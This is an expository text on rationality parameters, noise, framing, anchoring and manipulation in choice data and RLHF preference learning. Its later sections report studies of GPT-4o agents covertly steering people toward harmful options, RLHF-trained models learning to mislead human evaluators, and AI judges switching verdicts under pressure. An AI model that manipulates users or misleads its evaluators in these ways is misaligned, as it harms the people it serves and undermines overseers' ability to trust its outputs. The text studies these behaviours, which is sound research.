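A devaluation test can show whether someone's choices depend on the payout. The experimenter lets a person get used to an option, makes its outcome less valuable, and then watches her choose without feedback, so that she can't learn the new values from it. Two people might both choose A over B 95% of the time when A is better by 1, one with a β of 3 and no habit, and the other with a β of 1 and a habit weight of 2. If A lost so much value that B became better by 1, the first would choose A only 5% of the time, but the second would still choose it 73% of the time.

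The test needs a comparison group that also gets no feedback but whose outcome keeps its value. Otherwise, a general change in responding, like the one Kurtenbach and colleagues found, could be mistaken for an effect of devaluation.

A commuter who keeps taking a road after it becomes slower may do so out of habit or because she likes its view of the river. Closing the road for a month could distinguish these explanations. When it reopens, a commuter who likes the view should return to it, while a habitual one should stay on the road she used during the closure. The test can't distinguish habit from a liking for whatever is familiar, because that liking will also have shifted to the new road.

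Raising the stakes can help identify people who repeat themselves to save effort, because they should start to deliberate when more depends on the choice. The researcher has to estimate the habit weight φ separately at low and high stakes and see whether it falls, because people may switch even if their habit hasn't weakened. For example, a person with a β of 1 and a φ of 2 at both levels will choose the better option over her habitual one 88% of the time once it is better by 4.

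## Experiments on framing and the way a question is asked

A change of wording can reverse which option most people choose. In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two government programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The outcomes are the same in both versions, but 72% of the students chose the first programme when they read about lives saved and only 22% when they read about deaths.

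If Δr is the reward gap in favour of the sure programme, the Boltzmann formula gives a β·Δr of 0.94 for the lives-saved wording and −1.27 for the deaths wording. Pooling the answers gives −0.13, which makes the students look nearly indifferent between the programmes.

Each student saw only one wording, so the experiment doesn't show anyone switching. But the share choosing the sure programme differed by 50 percentage points between the two wordings. If the two groups were alike, at least half the students would have chosen the sure programme in the lives-saved wording and the gamble in the deaths wording.

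The disease problem was hypothetical, but wording also mattered in an experiment where one participant in ten played for real money. When Tversky and Kahneman offered a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, 42% of people chose the $30. Another group read about a game with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where they could have either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. They had to choose before the game started, so their overall chances were the same as the first group's, but 74% chose the $30.

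### One person and two wordings

Suppose a woman picks A 90% of the time when a question is worded one way and 10% of the time when the same question is worded another way. Her fitted β·Δr then depends on how often the researcher used each wording.

| Share of questions in the first wording | Picks A | Fitted β·Δr | Gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 2.2 | 82% |
| 75% | 70% | 0.85 | 58% |
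| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0% | 10% | −2.2 | 82% |

The last column assumes that the researcher picks the wording at random each time, in the proportions shown. With equal proportions, the woman's answers look just like coin tosses. David is an extreme case because his answer about an operation depended entirely on the wording.

A researcher who recorded the wordings can add a frame term to the formula, much like the habit term:

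log-odds of A = β·Δr + κ·f

where f is 1 for the first wording and −1 for the second. The best fit for this woman is β·Δr = 0 and κ = 2.2, whereas a coin-tosser would have a κ of 0.

Adding the frame term fits her choices, but it isn't enough to determine her preference. A β·Δr of 0 reflects her preference only if the two wordings shift her choices by equal amounts in opposite directions. If the first wording is neutral and the second misleading, she strongly prefers A. Both assumptions fit the same choices, so a researcher who wants to serve her needs some other reason to trust one wording more.

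### Choosing and pricing

People can also contradict themselves when they are asked for a different kind of answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between a safe bet and a long shot in several pairs. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, both pay about $3.95. About an hour later, the students stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

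The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of them put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Few students chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet, and 144 never did. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, but not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such obvious starting point.

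They also tested whether careless answers could explain the reversals. In their model, a person prefers the safe bet with the same probability p in both tasks, but makes mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a be the share of answers that favour the safe bet in both tasks and d the share that favour the long shot in both. Let b be the share where the student chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, and c the share with the opposite contradiction. The error rates then cancel out, which leaves

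p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)]

In the first experiment, a was 8.5%, b 42.5%, c 3.1% and d 45.9%, so the right side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. The test assumes, though, that everyone makes mistakes at the same rates.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, measured the noise in each person's answers by repeating the questions. Their 184 participants chose eight times between a 25% chance of £50 and an 80% chance of £12. They also chose between each bet and a range of sure sums, four times for each sum, and valued each bet four times using a slider.

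The researchers also used the choices involving sure sums to value each bet, by finding the sum that a person would pick over the bet half the time. With these values, only 13 people contradicted their direct choices between the two bets, 12 of them in the usual direction. With the median of each person's stated values, 118 people did, 117 of them in the usual direction.

Of those 117 people, 102 had chosen the safe bet eight times out of eight. Someone who really preferred the long shot, and therefore picked the safe bet less than half the time, would have less than a 1 in 256 chance of doing this, so noisy choices can't explain most of the reversals.

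People's stated values were also consistent across bets, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between two long shots and 0.85 between two similar safe bets. But the values people stated correlated only weakly with the values inferred from their choices, at 0.31 for the safe bet and 0.17 for the long shot. The average value of the long shot was £18.32 when people stated it and £6.55 when Loomes and Pogrebna inferred it from choices. A researcher could therefore get fairly consistent data from either method and reach very different conclusions about the same people.

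Noise measured in pounds also depends on the bet. The standard deviation of a person's four stated values averaged £4.32 for the long shot and £0.88 for the safe bet, so a β per pound would be about a fifth as large for the long shot. But as a share of the top prize, the noise was similar, at 9% for the long shot and 7% for the safe bet.

### Separating noise from preference

When answers differ between two formats, either the preferences or the amount of noise may have changed. To tell these apart, choice modellers often use a test that Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed in 1993. It describes each option by features, such as price and quality, and estimates a weight for each feature. A format that only adds noise lowers the rationality parameter β, which shrinks all the estimated weights by the same factor.

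1. Fit each format separately, which gives 2K weights in all.
2. Fit both formats together with one shared set of K weights, but let β differ between them. This takes K + 1 numbers.
3. Double the difference in log-likelihood between the two fits and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. A large value is evidence against shared preferences.
4. If the shared preferences survive, fit the data again with a single β. If the fit gets much worse, the formats differ in noise.

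Suppose people choose between phone contracts. On a plain list, a £5 saving adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing a contract and extra data adds 1. If a cluttered page halves these to 1 and 0.5, β has halved and the preferences may be unchanged. If the page changes them to 1 and 1.5, a change in β alone can't explain it, because data now matters more than the saving.

Bradley and Daly (1994), in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*, applied a scaling method of this kind to survey answers, which may simply become noisier as respondents tire.

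If most people choose the same option in both formats, a single pair of options isn't enough for the test, because a lower β and a weaker preference fit the answers equally well. The answers are more informative when the majority choice differs between formats. In the disease problem, the observed answers are about four million times less probable under the best model with a shared preference and a positive β in each group than under a model with separate preferences.

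The test also fails if a format makes people care less about everything, because all the weights then shrink together, as they do when β falls.

The test can also indicate a change in preferences where there is none. Suppose half the customers care mostly about price and half mostly about data, and the cluttered page confuses only those who care about price. The pooled weights will shift towards data although nobody's tastes have changed. A rejection can also mean that the researcher left out a feature that matters in only one format.

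### Gaps that noise alone can produce

Economists have often concluded that people lack stable preferences because their choices and valuations differ. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) work out which differences are possible when preferences are stable but the two methods of measuring them are noisy in different ways.

Suppose a lottery is worth £12 to someone, so she prefers £14 for certain by £2. A researcher could test this by asking her to choose between them or to state the lottery's value to her. If the noise in her choices follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of £4, she will choose the £14 about 69% of the time. If the noise in her stated values follows one with a standard deviation of £1, she will value the lottery below £14 about 98% of the time. The results differ by 29 percentage points, although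 her preference is the same.

If a person's preference is stable and noise is equally likely to push her choice either way, her probabilities of choosing A under the two wordings must both be above 50% or both below it. Someone who picks A 90% of the time under one wording and 10% under the other violates this consistency condition.

A group can violate the condition even if every member satisfies it. O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore derive the range of results possible for groups under three sets of assumptions, and compare 323 experiments from the earlier literature and 424 from two recent studies with these ranges. The table gives the share of experiments outside the possible range, with the share significantly outside it in brackets.

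| Assumptions besides stable preferences | Earlier experiments | Recent experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | 11% (3%) | 1% (0%) |
| Symmetric noise, unrelated to preferences | 16% (9%) | 4% (0.5%) |
| The same, with preferences also spread symmetrically | 45% (20%) | 23% (12%) |

The traditional test, which requires the two methods to give equal shares, rejects stable preferences in 67% of the earlier experiments and 55% of the recent ones.

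The same reasoning applies to the disease problem. Under the weakest assumptions, noise can produce a gap of up to 50 percentage points between the two wordings, which is exactly the gap that Tversky and Kahneman found. But this would require an odd population. For instance, 44% of people would have to prefer the sure programme, always choosing it in the lives-saved wording and tossing a coin in the deaths wording. The other 56% would have to prefer the gamble, tossing a coin in the lives-saved wording and always choosing the gamble in the deaths wording. If noise is unrelated to preferences, a 50-point gap is well outside the range that noise can produce.

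These tests are lenient because they use only two percentages. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, students favoured the safe bet in 51% of choices and 12% of valuations. These figures are too close to the edge of even the narrowest range to reject stable preferences, since the students might all have preferred the long shot and chosen almost at random. But Loomes and Pogrebna's participants, who mostly made the same choice eight times in a row, clearly did not choose at random.

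O'Donoghue and colleagues also found less support for stable preferences when they used more of the data. The recent studies recorded choices and valuations from the same people, in 84 groups of related questions. Assuming that preferences and noise both follow bell curves, they rejected the hypothesis that average preferences were the same in choices and valuations for 77% or 82% of the groups, depending on the method. The estimates showed more caution in choices about as often as in valuations, although earlier researchers had concluded that people are more cautious when they choose. When the questions involved a sure sum and a lottery, people tended to be more cautious in choices if the lottery had two outcomes, and in valuations if it had three. The rejections might also reflect the bell-curve assumptions, because the stated values were not symmetrically distributed.

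The estimates also suggest that β depends on the format. The standard deviation of choices was about twice that of valuations. Part of this variation comes from real differences between people, which are the same in both formats if preferences are stable. In that case, the noise must differ by more than a factor of two, so the same people would have a much lower β when choosing than when stating values. This comparison is only approximate, because preferences often seemed to differ between the formats.

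### Orderly answers to arbitrary anchors

The prices people say they would pay can be consistent with one another even when their general level depends on something irrelevant. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with numbers above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than students with numbers below it. But almost everyone offered more for a cordless keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines.

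Later attempts to repeat these results were less successful. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated another of the original experiments, in which people set a price for listening to unpleasant sounds, and found a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The size of the original effect therefore does not reliably predict its size elsewhere.

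When anchors do change people's valuations, they can distort estimates of β that use money to fix the scale of the rewards. Suppose a low anchor leads one student to value the keyboard at £20 and the trackball at £10, while a high anchor leads another to value them at £40 and £20, and both choose the keyboard 88% of the time. β is then 0.2 per pound for the first student and 0.1 for the second, although they choose equally consistently. A test of coherence, such as a revealed-preference index, would not detect the anchor's effect if each student saw only one anchor.

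### Whether a framing effect is a mistake

A frame may change what the person values, rather than interfere with a fixed preference as assumed so far. If the reward gap is 1 in favour of A in the first wording and 1 in favour of B in the second, the woman who was given two wordings has a β of 2.2 in both. If A is better by 1 in both wordings, the β that best fits all her answers is 0. Her choices alone can't show whether she is highly rational and her preference changes with the wording, or she has one fixed preference and chooses at random.

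Insurance is a good example of how frames could change values. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people buy it to protect against worry as well as risk, and that the labels on a policy can affect how much they worry. They describe an unpublished study of a vaccine that cuts the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found it more attractive when it gave full protection against one of two equally likely strains than when it worked in half of all cases. If full protection against one strain really leaves someone less worried, she benefits from choosing it, even though her risk of falling ill is the same.

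The two versions of the disease problem may also mean different things to readers. The sentence about saving 200 people leaves out what happens to the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will survive.

This defence is much harder to apply to another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems. They gave 150 people two decisions to make together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3% took the risky gain and the sure loss. But the popular combination amounts to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular one amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is plainly better. When the researchers showed another 86 people the combined bets, all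 of them chose the better one.

People's reactions when they learn of a contradiction are further evidence. In a third experiment, with real payouts, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students who had reversed their preferences. They published part of one interview, with a student who had chosen the safe bet all three times. He had valued it at 400 points each time, but valued the long shot at 500, 650 and then 550.

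Lichtenstein showed him how his answers could lose him points. She would sell him the long shot for 550 points, take it back in exchange for the safe bet he preferred, and then buy the safe bet back for 401. She would then have both bets again and 149 of his points, and could repeat the trade as long as he stuck to his answers. The student saw the problem and said he might change something. But he didn't want to lower his price for the long shot, which he still thought was worth more than 399 points, and he still preferred to play the safe bet.

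Six of the 11 students changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about the repeated trades, and two refused. Most of them changed an answer, which suggests that they saw the reversal as a mistake. However, the interviewer pressed harder the longer a student refused, so some may have changed their answers only to end the argument.

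## Experiments on manipulated choices

Manipulation here means influence that steers a choice by exploiting a weakness instead of giving reasons. A shop that falsely warns customers that an item is about to sell out manipulates them, while one that shows them an honest price comparison persuades them. People disagree about where the boundary lies. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) describes manipulation as covert influence with a hidden aim, and persuasion as transparent guidance through arguments. A charity that openly plays on donors' guilt is hard to classify under that definition, because it exploits a weakness but hides nothing.

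### Steady and erratic pushes

Suppose a woman with a β of 1 orders lunch every day through an app that offers two restaurants. The company behind the app earns more from one of them, the target, but its food is worse for her by 1. Left alone, she picks the target 27% of the time, and two of her choices agree 61% of the time. The app then starts to warn her, falsely, that the target is about to sell out. If the warning adds m to the log-odds,

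log-odds of the target = −β·Δr + m

where Δr is the reward gap in favour of the other restaurant. This m enters the formula as a habit does, but the company sets it.

| Push m | Picks the target | Gives the same answer twice | Inferred advantage of the target, assuming β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 61% | −1 |
| 1, every day | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2, every day | 73% | 61% | 1 |
| 4, every day | 95% | 91% | 3 |
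| 4, on a random half of days | 61% | 52% | 0.45 |
| 4 towards the target on half the days, 4 away from it on the rest | 48% | 50% | −0.08 |

A steady push of 4 makes her much more consistent, but she now gets her preferred lunch 5% of the time instead of 73%. A learner that assumes the correct β but doesn't account for the warnings infers that the target is better for her by 3. If the learner instead fixes the size of the gap at 1 and fits β, it estimates a β of 3, which makes her look three times as rational as before. Only a researcher who already knows which lunch she prefers will get a β of −3 and see that something is wrong.

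A weaker push of 1 cancels her preference, so she chooses each option half the time. A push of 2 swaps the two options' choice shares, so her repeat agreement is 61%, as it was without the push. A steady push makes her more consistent than she was only if it is more than twice β·Δr.

Erratic manipulation lowers β. If the warning appears on a random half of days, her repeat agreement falls to 52%. If a competitor's false warnings push her the other way on the remaining days, her choices look random, like those of the woman whose answers changed with the wording. A researcher who knows the rewards will then estimate a β of 0.08.

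### Steering people towards a target

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a program that learns to steer people's choices. They first trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played a simple game. They then trained the steering program against this network, because training it on real people would have taken too long. Finally, 157 new people played against the steering program.

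In each round, a player chose the left or the right square and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The program selected beforehand which squares would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 payouts to each square over the game. Players still picked the target square 70% of the time on average, though equal payouts might suggest 50%.

In simulated games, the program tended to put the target's payouts in rounds where the player was likely to pick the target, and to use up the other square's payouts when she was likely to miss them. Suppose a player picks the target in 70 of 100 rounds and collects 20 of its payouts, but collects only 3 from the other square in the remaining 30. She has seen the target pay 29% of the time and the other square 10%, so preferring the target is sensible given what she knows. A learning model like those in the retest experiments might give her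 an ordinary β, because the manipulation works through her estimates of the rewards and needn't change how noisily she acts on them.

The tactics were also specific to people. Simulated players that used a standard learning algorithm chose the target only 55% of the time against the same program.

In another task, Dezfouli and colleagues trained the program to cause mistakes instead of a particular choice. Players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, and the program controlled only the order of the shapes. Players made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. If a correct response is worth 1 more than an error, β falls from about 3.6 to 3.4. Someone who profits from other people's confusion will therefore lower those people's β, although steering them toward one particular choice may raise it.

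The same technique can also be used to benefit the people it steers. In a third task, players decided how much money to entrust to the program, which received three times that sum and could return part of it. A version trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply. Another version, trained to equalise earnings, left a smaller gap between its earnings and the players'.

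### Conversations with a hidden aim

Sabour and colleagues tested manipulation in conversations between 233 people and agents built on the language model GPT-4o. They randomly assigned each person to a neutral agent, a manipulative one, or a manipulative one that also had a list of psychological tactics. Participants considered three made-up situations, either financial, such as buying a fitness tracker on a given budget, or emotional, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Under their instructions, the manipulative agents would earn 100 points for steering the person to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and nothing for the good one.

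Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. They switched to a harmful option in about 60% of financial cases and 42% of emotional ones with the manipulative agents. They switched in 13% of emotional cases with the neutral agent, and in either 28% or 36% of financial ones, as the article's abstract and results differ. The list of tactics made little difference to how often people switched.

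On the log-odds scale, the gap between the neutral agent and the simpler manipulative one corresponds to a push of 1.1 to 1.6, well below the 4 in the lunch example. A push of this size would lower the lunch buyer's repeat agreement from 61% to between 50% and 54%. But if she had been indifferent between the restaurants, it would raise her agreement from 50% to between 62% and 72%. Manipulation of realistic strength may therefore make people look more consistent mainly when they had no strong preference beforehand. These figures assume that everyone is equally susceptible. If some people give in almost every time and others almost never, each of them could be far more consistent than the average suggests.

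Neither experiment measured repeat agreement or estimated a noise parameter. Dezfouli and colleagues recorded many choices per player, but each came after a different history of payouts. Sabour and colleagues' participants rated the same options before and after the conversation, so a changed rating could reflect either manipulation or ordinary inconsistency. The neutral group gives some idea of how much ratings change without a hidden aim.

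The trial measured only how well people's choices served an assigned goal, because the researchers decided which option was best for an imaginary customer or friend. Asking people whether the agent had manipulated them would have been a poor substitute, because in the financial situations, 87% of those who talked to the simpler manipulative agent found it helpful and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

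### Evaluators misled by trained models

People's choices can also be manipulated without anyone intending it. RLHF rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve, and some wrong outputs are more likely to win approval than others. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes errors harder to spot. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

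RLHF raised evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the outputs more correct. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong outputs. Its last column is calculated from these rates and gives the repeat agreement one would expect if everyone approved every wrong output with the same probability.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF | Expected repeat agreement, before and after |
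|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41% | 65% | 52%, 55% |
| Questions, general chatbot comparisons | 47% | 70% | 50%, 58% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 30% | 48% | 58%, 50% |

Under these assumptions, evaluators would look somewhat more consistent about the answers and less consistent about the programs, although they accepted more errors in both. This is because approval of wrong answers rose further above 50%, while approval of wrong programs rose only to 50%.

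Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the results. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the model's answers before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after RLHF. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, their wrong outputs misled people far less often, which suggests the flawed reward was responsible.

The evaluators also shared many of their mistakes. Their verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with correctness. If their mistakes were independent, the correlation between evaluators would be about 0.49², or 0.24. Adding more evaluators of the same kind would therefore remove some of the random noise but leave the shared errors.

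Each evaluator saw a question only once, so the study has no data on whether they would give the same answer twice. It recorded how confident people were on a five-point scale but didn't estimate a noise parameter. Evaluators with more time or better tools might have done better. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) later examined the same danger. Wu (2026) cites it in *Aligning to Illusions* for the finding that RLHF can make a model more flattering when annotators' labels already contain a bias.

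### Swapped answers and swapped labels

Wu's own experiment tests whether annotators notice when someone else changes their answer. People often don't, which psychologists call choice blindness. In the original choice blindness experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and did not notice 87% of the swaps at the time.

Fifty annotators each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some of the choices, they saw the response they had picked on a new page and had to justify it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice. Annotators did not report 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One annotator chose a response that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. She was then shown the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, and she praised it for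 being specific and accurate.

Some annotators may have noticed a swap without mentioning it. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the annotator's justification explicitly mentioned it, and 40% of annotators showed some awareness of the swaps at some point. Swaps were also harder to spot because the page didn't show the two responses side by side.

The 91% measures how often annotators failed to notice or report a swapped answer. It is not an estimate of β or of repeat agreement, because the swap came after the choice and nobody chose between the same two responses again. An annotator could pick the same response every time and still overlook the swap. The result does mean that asking annotators to explain their answers is a weak check on whether the recorded answers are theirs. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which giving people a false record of their choice influenced their later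 choices between faces and their voting intentions.

AI judges' choices can also be manipulated. Wu told language models that the response they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of switching to that response was 91%. A judge that almost always yields to the same pressure is very predictable, but its answers reveal little about its initial judgement.

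In a separate test, Wu randomly swapped labels in a large set of human comparisons and trained reward models on the result. The reward margin is the average difference between the scores of the preferred and the rejected response. It halved with 16% of labels swapped for a smaller model and with 33% swapped for a larger one. Pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons that the model gets right, barely changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and was still above 61% with 30% swapped.

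The Boltzmann formula shows why the two measures come apart. If people prefer a response with probability p and someone swaps a share s of the labels at random, the recorded share is

p′ = (1 − s)·p + s·(1 − p)

Randomly swapping labels has much the same effect as lowering β. With a reward gap of 2, people choose the better response 88% of the time. Swapping 10% of labels lowers this to 80%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.4. Swapping 20% halves the gap to 1.0, and swapping 30% reduces it to 0.6. The swap rate that halves the gap is therefore between Wu's two figures. The better response is still chosen more often until half the labels are swapped.

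Swaps that depend on the content can do more damage. Wu found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. This matters because weak manipulation is more likely to reverse a close choice than a clear one.

Wu chose the swap rates, so the test doesn't show how many labels are wrong in practice. The 91% figure doesn't show this either, because it is the share of deliberate swaps that annotators missed.

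### Training people to fit the model

Developers can also change how people answer so that the answers fit the preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this openly in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants first learned a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths.

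One rule ranks paths by the points earned so far, and another by how little their moves fall short of the best possible play. A path that collects a coin while driving away from the destination may rank higher under the first rule but lower under the second. The researchers tried to bring people's answers closer to one rule or the other by displaying the relevant scores, teaching the rule, or rewording the question. The table gives the share of answers that matched the intended rule in the control group, then in the influenced group.

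| Method | People per group | Points so far | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the scores | 39 to 43 | 49%, then 75% | 56%, then 76% |
| Teaching the rule | 10 | 54%, then 76% | 69%, then 75% |
| Teaching the rule, then testing in a new game | 10 | 60%, then 86% | 73%, then 73% |

Rewording the question had a smaller effect. Asking people which path had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which one they preferred brought their answers significantly closer to the points rule. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect.

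Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted a scale parameter, which has the same function as β, to each group's answers. They used it to compare how well each rule fitted the answers, not to measure the participants' consistency. They also didn't measure how often participants gave the same answer when shown the same choice again.

A better fit could mean that people are expressing their preferences more clearly or that they are following instructions. There is good evidence that people were following instructions when they used the points rule. Asked how often they agreed with the rule, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), people who had learned it gave a rating of only 4.2, compared with 6.3 for the rule about quality of play. During the test, the researchers also asked them which path had the highest score so far, while they asked the control group which path they preferred. A participant who added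 up the points correctly would fit the model perfectly, whatever she thought of the paths.

The researchers aimed to change how people express their goals without changing the goals. Since they had taught everyone the game's reward function, they could check whether the inferred rewards led to good play. Most of the methods helped. When people had learned the points rule and judged paths in the same game, however, their answers fitted that rule much better, but the inferred rewards still led to comparatively poor play. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from comparisons of points. In the new game, teaching the same rule improved the inferred rewards, so following the rule more closely isn't always harmful.

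People's own preferences don't come with an assigned reward function to check against. A developer could instead test whether the inferred preferences predict choices that people make without instructions, or show people the consequences of the rule and ask whether they still accept it. A higher β on the trained task can't replace either test, because obedience also raises β.

### How β can still reveal a push

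β can still help to detect manipulation if the researcher has an unmanipulated baseline. If the lunch buyer's records go back to before the warnings, her log-odds of choosing the target rise from −1 to 3 although the menu is the same. Ten orders from each period would usually be enough to notice this, since a rise from 3 in 10 to 9 in 10 is already statistically significant (p = 0.02). A push of 1.4, about the size that Sabour and colleagues found, is harder to spot. The researcher would need about 32 orders from each period for an 80% chance of detecting it.

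The researcher must track the direction of the participant's choices as well as their consistency. A push of 2 leaves her repeat agreement unchanged. β stays at 1 if the researcher infers the rewards separately from each period, but drops to −1 if the researcher keeps the rewards inferred from the first period.

The baseline can also come from other people, as in the trial with the neutral agent. Without the neutral-agent group, one might have blamed manipulation for all the switches to harmful financial options, including the 28% or 36% that occurred anyway.

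A push that varies is easier to detect than a constant one. If the app shows its warning only on some days and the researcher knows which, she can estimate m directly, just as she could the effect of a recorded wording. If she doesn't know, the drop in β can still prompt her to look for something that changes from day to day. But tiredness or an unfamiliar task can also lower β, so the drop alone doesn't show that anyone is manipulating the user.

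The same holds for swapped labels. Wu's statistical tests detected swapping even when it affected just 10% of labels, but they required either several trained models or a set of labels known to be clean, and developers usually have neither.

Even a clear shift from the baseline could come from either manipulation or persuasion. Truthful news that the target restaurant has hired a much better cook could also raise her log-odds by 4. To tell the two apart, the researcher would have to look at what the app told her, and perhaps see what she orders once she knows the warnings were false. If the app has shown its warnings since her first order, the researcher has no earlier period to use as a baseline.

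## Evidence from the annotation of AI outputs

Developers who train chatbots collect people's comparisons in bulk, but the usual training method doesn't estimate β from them. It adjusts the reward model's scores to minimise

loss = −Σ log{1 / [1 + exp(−β·(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))]}

Annotators' comparisons determine only the product of β and the reward gap between two answers, so developers usually set β to 1 and include the scale in the rewards. If annotators prefer one answer to another 88% of the time, for example, the model learns a reward gap of about 2.

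Carelessness among annotators only makes the learned reward gaps smaller. If annotators pick the better answer 73% of the time, the model learns a gap of 1, whether they were careless or were careful but had a weaker preference.

Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 that a fixed 10% of answers were random. The rewards can't absorb this randomness, but the researchers chose the figure in advance, so it doesn't measure anyone's carelessness.

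### Annotators with different βs

Comparisons contain some information about β when several annotators judge the same pairs. If one annotator picks an answer 88% of the time and another picks it 62% of the time, their log-odds are about 2 and 0.5. If they share a reward function, the first annotator's β is about four times the second's. If the second annotator cares less about answers of this kind, the ratio measures that difference in preference instead.

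Some researchers have avoided the problem by supplying β themselves. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, simulated four teachers with different specialities. Each teacher's β is 1 at the centre of the speciality and falls towards 0 away from it, so it depends on both the teacher and the question. On a pole-balancing task, the learner averaged a score of 756 when it always asked the teacher with the highest β and 396 when it picked teachers at random. On a walking task, the scores were 890 and 259. These are averages of only five runs, and the pole-balancing scores varied widely. The learner was also given the true βs, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge would not be possible with real people.

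*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman et al., 2023) also takes each teacher's β as known in advance. The learner calculates which teacher's answer would most improve its estimate of the reward, and this is often a less rational teacher. The learner can infer the size of the reward gap from such a teacher's mistakes, as in the simulations of biased people, but only if it knows her β. If she picks one answer over another 62% of the time, its reward is higher by about 0.5 if her β is 1, but by about 2 if her β is 0.25.

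Other methods try to learn β from the comparisons. According to *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026), *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata and colleagues, 2024) estimates shared rewards together with the ratios between the trainers' βs. The ratios are meaningful because the trainers are assumed to share the same rewards.

Lerner uses the same assumption to let β vary between situations. In his model, β and the reward are both weighted sums of a situation's features, and behaviour depends on their product. One person's behaviour isn't enough to determine which factor is the reward and which is β, but if several people share a goal, the reward is the factor they have in common. The method recovered the parameters of simulated people in a small grid, but Lerner didn't run the experiments he had planned with human data.

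### An annotator with a negative β

Hosseini and colleagues' method learns a "trust" value for each annotator, which multiplies the reward gap as β does. This value can be negative, so the method can reverse and use the answers of an annotator who consistently picks the worse option.

If the annotators' comparisons overlap enough, the data provably determine the rewards and the trust values up to a change of scale and sign. The undetermined sign is the serious problem, because the method could learn all the rewards backwards. To prevent this, the method starts with equal trust in every annotator and a reward of zero for every output. The first training step then follows the majority, and later steps raise the trust values of annotators who agree with the majority.

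In tests with three reliable annotators and one who tended to pick the worse option, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs, with average trust values of about 0.84 and −0.84. With one reliable annotator and three unreliable ones, it got the direction wrong in all 200 runs. When the reward started from large random values instead of zero, the method found the right direction in only 36% of runs, even with three reliable annotators out of four.

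All these annotators were simulated and shared one reward function, apart from their noise and reversals. Real annotators may disagree because they want different things. Suppose three quarters of them prefer short answers on every question and the rest always prefer long ones. The method would probably give those who prefer long answers negative trust and count their votes as support for short answers, even if they were sincere and consistent.

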